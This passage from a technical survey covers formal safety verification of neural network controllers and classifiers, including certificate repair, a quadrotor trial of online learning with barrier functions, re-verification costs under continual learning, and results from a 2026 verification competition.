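Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify a family of linear controllers before training and use it as a shield during training and deployment. The difficulty of verification therefore doesn't depend on the neural network's size, and they report results for systems with more than 800 dimensions. Their method handles linear systems with bounded noise, and nonlinear ones only through linear approximations. Its guarantee holds with high probability for a fixed number of steps, whereas Revel's invariant has no time limit. The shield also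 stays fixed during training, so it can't allow the network more freedom as the network learns.

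## Studies of certificate repair, and a physical trial of online learning

Most proofs in the previous section assume that the unsafe states never change. If a new obstacle appears, or an update alters the controller, the old proof can fail. A repair then changes the certificate, the controller or both. If the change affects few states, repair takes less work than starting again because the old proof still covers the rest.

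For example, let the state x lie between 0 and 1, and let the controller halve it at every step. The system starts between 0.3 and 0.4, and states from 0.9 upwards are unsafe. When time advances in steps, the conditions on a barrier function B become:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- B(next state) ≤ λ·B(x) at every state that is not unsafe, for some constant λ between 0 and 1.

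As in continuous time, B then never rises above zero. B(x) = x − 0.8 meets all three conditions with λ = 0.5.

Suppose an obstacle appears between 0.6 and 0.7. B is negative there, so the second condition fails, although the system never reaches those states. Changing the barrier to B(x) = x − 0.5 restores the proof, and the controller can stay as it is. If the obstacle covered 0.15 to 0.25 instead, a system starting at 0.4 would enter it after one step, so no certificate could exist and the controller would have to change.

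### Refitting a barrier around a new obstacle

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a trained controller and a neural network that serves as its barrier function. When a new obstacle appears, they draw a box around it, by default five times as wide as the obstacle in each direction. The old controller and barrier still apply outside the box. Inside it, the method tries three repairs in turn:

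1. Keep the controller, copy an existing barrier network, and solve for new weights in the copy's last layer.
2. If no such weights work, adjust the controller inside the box as well, solving for the last layer again after each adjustment.
3. If that runs out of time, train a new controller and a new barrier for the box from scratch.

The first stage is fast because its constraints are linear. The last layer computes B(x) as a weighted sum of features, the outputs of the previous layer. With the earlier layers and the controller fixed, the features are known numbers at any state and the next one. Only the last layer's weights are unknown, and no constraint multiplies them together. In the example above, the features could be x and 1, so B(x) = a·x + c. The conditions then include 0.4a + c ≤ 0, 0.6a + c > 0 and 0.5c ≤ 0, and a linear program can find a = 1 and c = −0.5. Wei and Liu's re-checks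 of ordinary networks were also fastest when only the last layer changed.

The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, but a linear program can include only a finite number of constraints. Lv and colleagues check a grid of states and tighten each condition by a margin that covers how much its value can change between a grid point and the states around it. If every state in the example is within 0.05 of a grid point and B has a slope of 1, the margin for the first two conditions is 0.05. The repaired barrier passes, with values of −0.1 at 0.4 and 0.1 at 0.6. The margins are valid only if the method uses correct upper limits on how quickly the features, the controller and the system's motion can change.

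The program also measures how far each constraint is from holding and minimises the total. If the total is zero, the barrier is valid inside the box. Otherwise, the second stage uses the total as a loss and changes the controller's weights to reduce it.

The old and new barriers must also satisfy the third condition together when the system crosses the edge of the box. The method uses a reachability calculation to find the states just before and after each crossing, then checks the condition there. It may multiply the new barrier by a positive constant to satisfy the condition. The proof for the rest of the state space needs no further work.

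Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems, adding five obstacles to each, one after another. The table compares the method with retraining the whole controller and barrier.

| System | Stage that repaired the first obstacle | Time for the first obstacle | Time for each later obstacle | Full retraining for the first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (nonlinear test system) | 2 | 68 s | 14–15 s | 1,516 s |
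| B2 (nonlinear test system) | 2 | 50 s | 11–54 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 322 s | 28–29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 3 | 932 s | 83–86 s | Failed |

All 20 repairs succeeded, 15 of them in the first stage. Full retraining produced a certified controller within two hours in only three of the 20 cases. The paper reports an average speed-up of 17.3 times, but this covers only those three cases, with individual speed-ups ranging from 3.5 to 26 times.

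Local retraining is a more informative comparison. In the 15 cases that the first stage solved, it took 9 to 15 seconds, while training a new controller and barrier for the same box took 3 to 12 minutes. The first stage was 17 to 50 times faster, not counting the check at the edge of the box. So limiting the problem to a box made it solvable, and reusing the old barrier's features then saved most of the remaining time.

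Both the choice of barrier to copy and the box size affected repair. On Mountain Car and Pendulum, the first two stages always failed when they started from the original barrier, but a barrier trained for the first box worked for every later box. Boxes at 0.6 times the default size left too little room for a repair on any of the four systems, while boxes at 1.4 times the default needed the second or third stage.

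After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original. Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield. With three obstacles on B1, the shield used 573 seconds of computing over 200 runs, and 3% of the runs failed. The repairs took 96 seconds in total, and no runs failed. This advantage depends on the obstacle staying in place, because a repair is worthwhile only if it is used repeatedly.

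Until a repair finishes, the system has no certificate near the new obstacle. The first repair for the pendulum took more than 15 minutes, so a real machine would have to stop or stay away from the obstacle during that time. The proof also assumes that the obstacle's position and the equations of motion are known.

These experiments changed the surroundings rather than the controller, which is what training changes. The same linear program could be used with an updated controller, since the controller's weights enter it as fixed numbers. But an ordinary training step can change the action at every state, and the old proof would then hold nowhere. The second stage avoids this by using the new weights only inside the box.

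### Tracing a failure back to an earlier action

In the earlier example of a car going too fast to stop, changing the last action before the crash would not help. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 4 metres per second. Braking cuts its speed by 1 metre per second at the start of each one-second step, but the controller never brakes. From a gap of 12 metres, the gap shrinks to 8, then 4, then 0. If the car brakes at 4 metres, it ends that step 1 metre from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second, and hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes again. It has to start braking at 8 metres, which leaves gaps of 5, 3 and 2 metres before it stops.

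Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe ReachECO, a method that finds such earlier actions from a failed verification. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and take the same action everywhere in a cell:

1. Enclose the reachable states one step at a time, until some of them could lead to an unsafe state.
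2. At those states, look for another action that is safe for one step.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer. Repeat this as often as necessary.
4. Turn each successful search into a constraint on the actions in the cells it passes through. Then use a solver to choose one action per cell so that all the constraints hold, preferring actions close to the original ones.
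5. Change those cells and resume verification from the earliest step that the change could affect.

Step 4 is necessary because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. If the solver finds such a conflict, ReachECO looks further back in time for another way to avoid one of the failures. It also records losing states, from which no available action can prevent a later failure, so that it does not search them again. In the example, a gap of 4 metres at 4 metres per second is a losing state.

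The experiments used differentiable weightless controllers, which replace multiplication by weights with small lookup tables. Gradient descent can train them, but the finished controller is an exact digital circuit. Its input stage compares each measurement with a list of thresholds, and each cell corresponds to one combination of results. The repair adds a circuit that detects when the input is in one of the chosen cells and applies a stored correction to the output. In every other cell the correction is zero, so the action is unchanged.

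An ordinary dense network has no such cells. Its output can vary continuously with the state, and changing one weight can affect the output at many states. Kresse and colleagues tried REASSURE, an existing method that adds a local patch to a ReLU network. The patch needed 2,350 extra parameters, and their ReLU verifier could not handle the patched architecture, so that repair has no certificate. Further training would be a problem even for a weightless controller, because its patch adds a fixed correction to the output. If training changed the output in a repaired cell, the corrected action would change too and need another check.

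The paper proves three properties of the repair procedure:

- Soundness means that any controller ReachECO returns as certified is safe for the stated number of steps, or for unlimited time if the reachable set stops growing. This relies on bounds that include every state the system can visit, even between control steps.
- Termination means that the procedure always ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". The proof uses the fact that there are finitely many cells, actions and steps.
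- Conditional completeness means that ReachECO finds a repair if some choice of actions would pass its own reachability check. The search must consider those actions, and the solver must not run out of time.

Completeness therefore doesn't cover safe controllers that the bounds are too loose to certify, or repairs that use actions outside the search. Searching every action is impractical when there are many, so the experiments tried only a few.

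| Simulated task | Controllers repaired or verified | Average or individual times | Policy cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, given only the collision states | 5 | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Cruise control, given all losing states | 5 | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 0.25, 0.38 and 1.09 h | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |
| Car steering past two obstacles | 1 | 42 s | 39 cells |

All the controllers in the table received certificates. In the cruise-control task, the certificates have no time limit. Average reward there rose from 2,434 to 3,861. A form of counterexample-guided training, given the same losing states and applied to the same type of controller, took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells. Another method fine-tuned a network without being given the losing states and produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

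On the steering task, the original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, yet verification failed at the third step. Some of the 39 changed cells lie in regions those runs almost never reached. These cells may correspond to rare failures that the runs missed, or the bounds may have been too loose to prove the original actions safe. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, so some of the repairs may have changed harmless behaviour.

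### Learning the effect of wind during flight

Neither repair method lets a network keep learning while the machine is in use. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does so with a small quadrotor, but the network learns about the aircraft's motion instead of choosing its actions. Engineers supply a simple model of how the quadrotor responds to commands, and the network learns the residual, the part of the motion that the model leaves out, such as the effect of wind.

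A separate safety controller takes the command that would best follow the planned route and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a barrier condition. It allows for the worst residual within a distance D of the network's prediction. If the network predicts that wind accelerates the quadrotor towards an obstacle at 1.0 m/s² and D is 0.3 m/s², the controller allows for 1.3 m/s². The system installs a newly trained network about twice a second, updates D ten times a second and computes 100 commands a second.

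The guarantee depends on D and doesn't require a verifier to check the network's weights, so training can change the weights freely as long as D is large enough. Revel similarly separates learning from safety, but an engineer fixes its worst-case model in advance. Neural Barriers estimates D from the network's recent errors, using conformal prediction. With 100 equally weighted errors and a target of 90%, D would be the 91st smallest error. The method gives newer errors more weight because the wind can change.

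The 90% target applies to each prediction and doesn't give a 90% guarantee for a whole flight. If misses were independent, the chance that 100 predictions in a row all fell within their bounds would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Real misses probably cluster, though, and a miss does not always lead to a violation. Even for a single prediction, the target is reliable only if recent errors are a good guide to the next one.

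The true residual is also unknown during a flight, so the method has to estimate the network's errors. Pan and colleagues offer two ways to do this:

- The first estimates the residual from the change between successive measured states. It is an approximation, and noise in the measurements affects it.
- The second uses errors in the predicted state, together with limits on how quickly the residuals and trajectories can change. A theorem supports it, but someone has to supply valid limits.

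The theorem's proof compares predictions one unit of time apart, while the algorithm measures prediction errors over a sampling step of 0.01 seconds. The formula therefore seems to require limits expressed per sampling step, and it can fail if the units are seconds. For example, if the true residual is a constant acceleration of 1 m/s² and the network predicts zero, the velocity error after one step is 0.01 m/s. Because neither residual changes, the formula gives a bound of about 0.02, far below the true error of 1.

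In simulation, neither version of the method entered a forbidden zone in any reported test. With the approximate version, the true residual was within the predicted range 57% to 82% of the time, against a target of 60%. The theorem-based version was much more cautious. In a test with one obstacle and a disturbance that changed over time, it stayed 2.62 metres from the obstacle on average while learning online, compared with 0.36 metres for the approximate version and 1.59 metres for a robust controller without learning. In that test, the theorem-based version lost the advantage that learning was supposed to provide.

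### The quadrotor trial

The physical trial used a 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure of eight indoors while three fans produced a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The controller had to keep it at least 1 metre horizontally from the centres of two obstacles. The planned route went up to 20 centimetres into these forbidden zones, so the safety controller had to intervene. Pan and colleagues set the target for D at 90% and used the approximate version, so the flights did not test the theorem.

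The barrier function h has the opposite sign from B, so a negative h means the quadrotor is inside a forbidden zone. The table gives averages over five trials per controller.

| Controller | Share of time with h below zero | Lowest h | Average distance from the zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no learning, no wind | 0.00% | 0.07 | 0.13 m |
| Robust, no learning | 0.06% | 0.02 | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, with a fixed formula for the wind | 53.14% | −0.11 | 0.06 m |
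| Online 500 | 1.43% | −0.23 | 0.18 m |
| Online 2400 | 0.38% | −0.01 | 0.16 m |
| Pre-trained, first stage | 0.41% | −0.03 | 0.14 m |
| Pre-trained, second stage | 1.38% | −0.05 | 0.12 m |

"Online 500" starts training its first network after 500 samples, or about 4 seconds of flight, and "Online 2400" starts after about 20 seconds. The figures of 1.43% and 0.38% are shares of flight time, not of flights that failed, and amount to about 2.1 and 0.6 seconds inside a forbidden zone in a 150-second flight. If h is the squared distance minus the squared limit, as in the simulations, its lowest values correspond to going about 12 and 0.5 centimetres too close.

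Waiting for more data probably helped, since the early flight paths were also steadier. But each setting had only five trials, and the paper gives no spread for these figures. More training did not always reduce violations. Flights from the second stage of pre-training passed closer to the obstacles than those from the first and spent more time inside the zones.

Online 2400 flew 11 centimetres closer to the zones on average than the robust controller without learning, which is useful in a tight space, but it spent about six times as long inside them. The averages show that both pre-trained controllers violated the limit, although the paper describes their safety as preserved throughout. That description may be true of the flights it plots.

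These violations do not by themselves contradict a probabilistic guarantee, but they do not confirm it either, because 0.38% is the share of time spent inside a zone, while the 90% target is for how often the residual is within its predicted range. The flights also depended on estimated velocities and on the quadrotor following its acceleration commands, and an error in either could cause a violation even when D was large enough. The method is certifiable only in the sense that its assumptions imply safety with some probability, so the quadrotor did not have a safety certificate in the stricter sense of a proof.

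In simulation, researchers know the true residual, so they can measure how often the predicted range contains it. They can also repeat the same conditions many times. But a simulation includes only the errors programmed into it, and here the simulated robot measured its state accurately and followed its commands. A physical flight test includes sensor noise, delays and real airflow, but researchers can only estimate the true residual.

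Flight records could help distinguish the possible causes of each violation. Researchers could compare the residual measured just before the quadrotor entered the zone with the predicted range. If the residual was well outside the range, D was probably too small. If it was inside, they would need to check the position estimates, the delay or the response to commands.

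## What the methods cost, and whether they scale to continual and online learning

The quadrotor's software installed a newly trained network about twice a second. Its safety argument did not depend on the weights, but a system that had to verify each network before installing it would have had about half a second to do so. A company that fine-tunes a classifier once a month has weeks to verify each version. How hard it is to keep a certificate valid therefore depends mainly on how many networks need one and how soon.

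### A cost model

Suppose K updates each need a certificate and a full check takes time V. Checking every network from scratch takes K·V in total. If reusing earlier work makes each check s times as fast, the total is K·V/s. With certified regions, the total is m·R + K·c, where m is the number of regions needed during training, R is the time to compute one region, and c is the time for one projection.

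The figures in this table are illustrative, not measured. They assume 10,000 updates, a full check that takes 60 seconds, a twofold speed-up from reuse, and ten regions that take 600 seconds each.

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full check after every update | 10,000 × 60 s | 6.9 days |
| Re-check that reuses earlier work | 10,000 × 30 s | 3.5 days |
| Certified regions | 10 × 600 s, plus projections | 1.7 hours, plus projections |

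The projections probably add little training time. In the timing test by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, training inside the box took about 14 seconds longer than ordinary gradient descent, not counting the time to compute the box. With the paper's usual settings, the second task has about 940 training steps, so each projection took roughly 15 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 projections take two and a half minutes.

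In this example, computing a region takes as long as 20 re-checks, so a region saves time only if training makes more than 20 updates before needing another. If s were 27, the best ratio Wei and Liu measured when every layer changed, the region would have to last for about 270 updates.

K counts only the networks that need a certificate. If training happens offline and only the last of 10,000 networks is deployed, a single 60-second check is enough and takes less time than any of the three totals in the table.

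### What the model leaves out

The model uses one average for V, but verification times vary enormously. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test of six image classifiers trained with methods meant to make proofs easier. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound. For one classifier, it failed to settle 1,433 of 10,000 robustness properties within 1,000 seconds each. Those failures alone would take almost 17 days if one machine ran them one at a time. After an update to the classifier, all 10,000 properties would need to be checked again.

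The model also doesn't account for whether training achieves anything. It counts a run that spends 1.7 hours at the edge of its region as short, even if the region excludes every useful update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. After the first task, their network was so confident in the first classes that its weights might have needed to move a long way before it predicted any others. To reduce this confidence, they added a training penalty for confident answers to random noise. A developer who plans to use certified regions may therefore have to prepare the network while it is still learning its first task.

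The region left for training also shrinks over a sequence of tasks if the weights must stay inside every task's region. For example, suppose each task allows a single weight to move by at most r in either direction from its value at the end of that task. The intersection of these intervals has width 2r minus the distance between the highest and lowest of those values. That distance can't exceed r, because each value had to lie inside all the earlier intervals. The intersection is therefore at least r wide, half the width of the first interval, however many tasks follow.

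Unequal intervals restrict the weights more, because the intersection is never wider than the narrowest interval. Suppose each task nearly freezes a random 10% of the weights. Then 59% of the weights can still move freely after five tasks, 12% after 20, and about 0.5% after 50. The decline would be slower if the tasks depended on the same weights. InterContiNet could still learn after 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, so shrinkage doesn't always stop learning by then.

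Computing a new certified region around the current weights can allow them to change further, but only if they satisfy the specification with some margin. If training pushed the small network into the upper corner of its first symmetric box, the largest symmetric box around that point would have a half-width below 0.0001, less than a thousandth of the first box's half-width. If the current weights violate the specification, no certified region can contain them. SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, returns an empty region if the source policy fails its test.

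Recomputing regions takes little time for small networks. With a replay buffer, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allowed up to seven recomputations per task in the class-incremental setting. Over five tasks, that is at most 33 regions, including the one the method computes after each task. If each took 12.9 seconds, as in the timing test, the total would be about seven minutes. It is harder to find regions large enough for the network to keep learning, especially in deep networks, where loose bounds can leave the early layers almost frozen.

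### How large the demonstrations are

The table lists some of the largest demonstrations of each approach.

| Approach | Network | Inputs the proof covers | Updates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-checking from a saved search tree (Ugare and colleagues) | Up to 9,508 neurons | Small changes to one image at a time | 1 |
| Re-checking during training (Wei and Liu) | 4 layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer | About 93% of an input region | 100 training steps |
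| Certified region for a classifier (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues) | 2 small convolutional layers and a dense layer | Average over a sample of images | 4 further tasks |
| Certified region for a policy (Anisimov and colleagues) | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Every critical state in a small grid | 1 further task |
| Verifier-in-the-loop training (Shi and colleagues) | 8 neurons per hidden layer | A region with eight state variables | None after the final certificate |
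| Shield outside the network (Xiong and Jagannathan) | Any size, because nobody verifies it | Systems with more than 800 dimensions | Any number |

Network size alone is a misleading measure of difficulty, because certifying a whole region of states, as Shi and colleagues did, is much harder than certifying the inputs near a single image. Certified regions have also worked with larger models, but they covered only the weights of a final classifier.

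The shield entirely avoids the problem of changing weights, but it suits physical systems better than image or text classifiers, which have no equivalent of a safe backup action.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The annual verification competition measures progress in proofs about fixed networks. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the problems on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU).

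The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (its weights and biases). Its 18 specifications allowed changes to anything from one pixel of an image to all 150,528 of its colour values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 within time limits that averaged 20 minutes. VGGNet16 has far more parameters than any network in the update experiments whose weights could all change.

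Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify, though. The competition also included two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models but have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 specifications for these transformers within the limit of 100 seconds each. Transformers are hard to bound partly because they multiply together values that both depend on the input.

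Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they found a counterexample, so they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The organisers penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

Even the winner received one penalty for an incorrect result, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from verifiers. If that rate of about one in 3,000 applied to ordinary checks, 10,000 updates would produce about three wrong answers. The true rate on easier problems may well be lower. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to produce proofs as a long-term goal. A separate program could then check each proof, which would add some time to each update.

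None of the benchmarks they describe has uncertain weights or measures a re-check after an update, so the competition provides realistic values for V but not for s or R.

### Language models

Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, 58 times as many as VGGNet16. The results on tiny vision transformers suggest that the transformer architecture would be an obstacle even if the models were the same size. Researchers have begun to work on bounding methods for large GPT models, as in ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper that Ladner and colleagues cite.

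A verifier also needs a specification, and researchers have not agreed on a formal one for the safety of a language model. A rule such as "Never give harmful medical advice" defines neither a set of inputs nor a condition on the model's numerical outputs. Language models generate text one token at a time and feed each token back in as input, so loose bounds would compound as they do for a controller.

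The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows how researchers can replace such a requirement with one that a verifier can handle. One of its two datasets concerns questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical queries. The benchmark's designers took the following steps:

1. Generate variations of a sentence that keep its meaning, by changing characters or words or by rephrasing it with a language model.
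2. Use an embedding model to turn every variation into a list of 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 specifications. It proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such failures.

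A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The verifier's answer to the formal question was complete, but that question only approximates the original requirement. According to the designers, language verification researchers had not agreed on common benchmarks, even for classifiers this small.

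### Reasons for optimism, and their limits

Verifiers have become much faster. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds.

Building a good verifier may also be getting easier. A team at Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. It came second, solving 3,108 problems with no penalties in the main track.

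Bounds that take little compute are enough for some problems. An entry called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples, then tried CROWN's bounds without any branch and bound. It proved 544 specifications in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a malware-detection benchmark, it proved 120 of the 121 specifications that α,β-CROWN proved. The main-track result probably understates how often simple bounds are enough, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that such bounds could solve. Even so, many specifications require branch and bound, and its running time is hard to predict.

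The competition's new specification format also allows one query to refer to several networks. An engineer could therefore ask directly how far an updated network's outputs can be from the old network's, as in differential verification.

Updating only the last layer is the most promising shortcut. The earlier layers don't change, so the range of possible hidden values only has to be calculated once. If w in the small network stays at 1, the hidden value always lies between 0 and 1, and the network is safe whenever v is at most 1. Checking an update then takes one comparison, which never rejects a safe value of v.

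This works with larger last layers too. For a linear output condition and a fixed set of hidden values, the safe settings of the last layer form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two safe settings is also safe. Training can therefore project onto the whole set instead of a box inside it. Spending hours computing the bounds on the hidden values is acceptable because training needs them only once.

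However, the last layer can use only the features that the earlier layers provide. If the small network also received negative inputs, its hidden value would be zero for all of them with w fixed at 1, so no choice of v could make the network respond differently to −1 and −0.5. A new task that depends on such a distinction requires changes to earlier layers. In a very deep network, the bounds on the hidden values may also be too loose to leave any useful settings, however long the calculation runs.

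### Fine-tuning, task sequences and online learning

When a network is fine-tuned only occasionally, verifying the new version from scratch is usually practical if the original could be verified, so reusing earlier verification results would help but isn't essential. If the network is updated twelve times a year and each check takes a day, verification takes twelve days of computing a year, and the old network can stay in service during each check.

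Certified regions are more useful when someone has to approve updates before they are made. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point to US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that permit planned updates to medical models if the developer can show in advance that they are safe. A certified region could provide that evidence for the property it covers.

In task-by-task continual learning, the number of certificates is still small if the system changes networks only between tasks. With a one-hour check per task, twenty tasks need 20 hours of verification. Retraining after failed checks may take more time than that. If nine in ten trained networks violate an earlier specification, and each attempt is independent, a task needs ten rounds of training on average. Training inside a certified region avoids those failures, but may not reach the desired accuracy on the new task.

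The experiments support this use over a handful of tasks, for small networks and for classifiers on top of frozen features. For longer sequences of tasks, a replay buffer for computing new regions seems important.

Online learning with a deadline is much harder, because the slowest check matters more than the average one. Suppose an update arrives every second and each re-check takes 30 seconds. The verifier can check only one network in 30, so the system would have to skip the others and keep using the latest one that passed. By the time a network passes, its weights are 30 seconds old. Startup can add to the delay. The competition's organisers measured a startup time of 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, although a verifier that runs continuously would start only once.

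Deadlines are easier to meet with a certified region, because clipping the weights takes a short and predictable time. A separate computer can prepare the next region in the background. If that takes 600 seconds and ten updates arrive per second, the current region must last for 6,000 updates. Training might reach the region's edges after 500 updates. The network would stay safe, but learning could largely stall for the remaining nine minutes.

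The weights will also have moved by the time the new region is ready, possibly outside it. The software can then project them onto the region. This is safe because every network in the region has passed the safety check, but it may undo some recent learning.

Of the experiments described so far, Wei and Liu's, with 100 updates, comes closest to certifying a whole network while it learns, but the proofs were incomplete and the updates came from a prepared training run. Training only the last layer on frozen features is a more realistic way to learn online with a certificate. For now, a robot that must adapt all of its network's layers while moving would need a shield that keeps it safe whatever the network learns.
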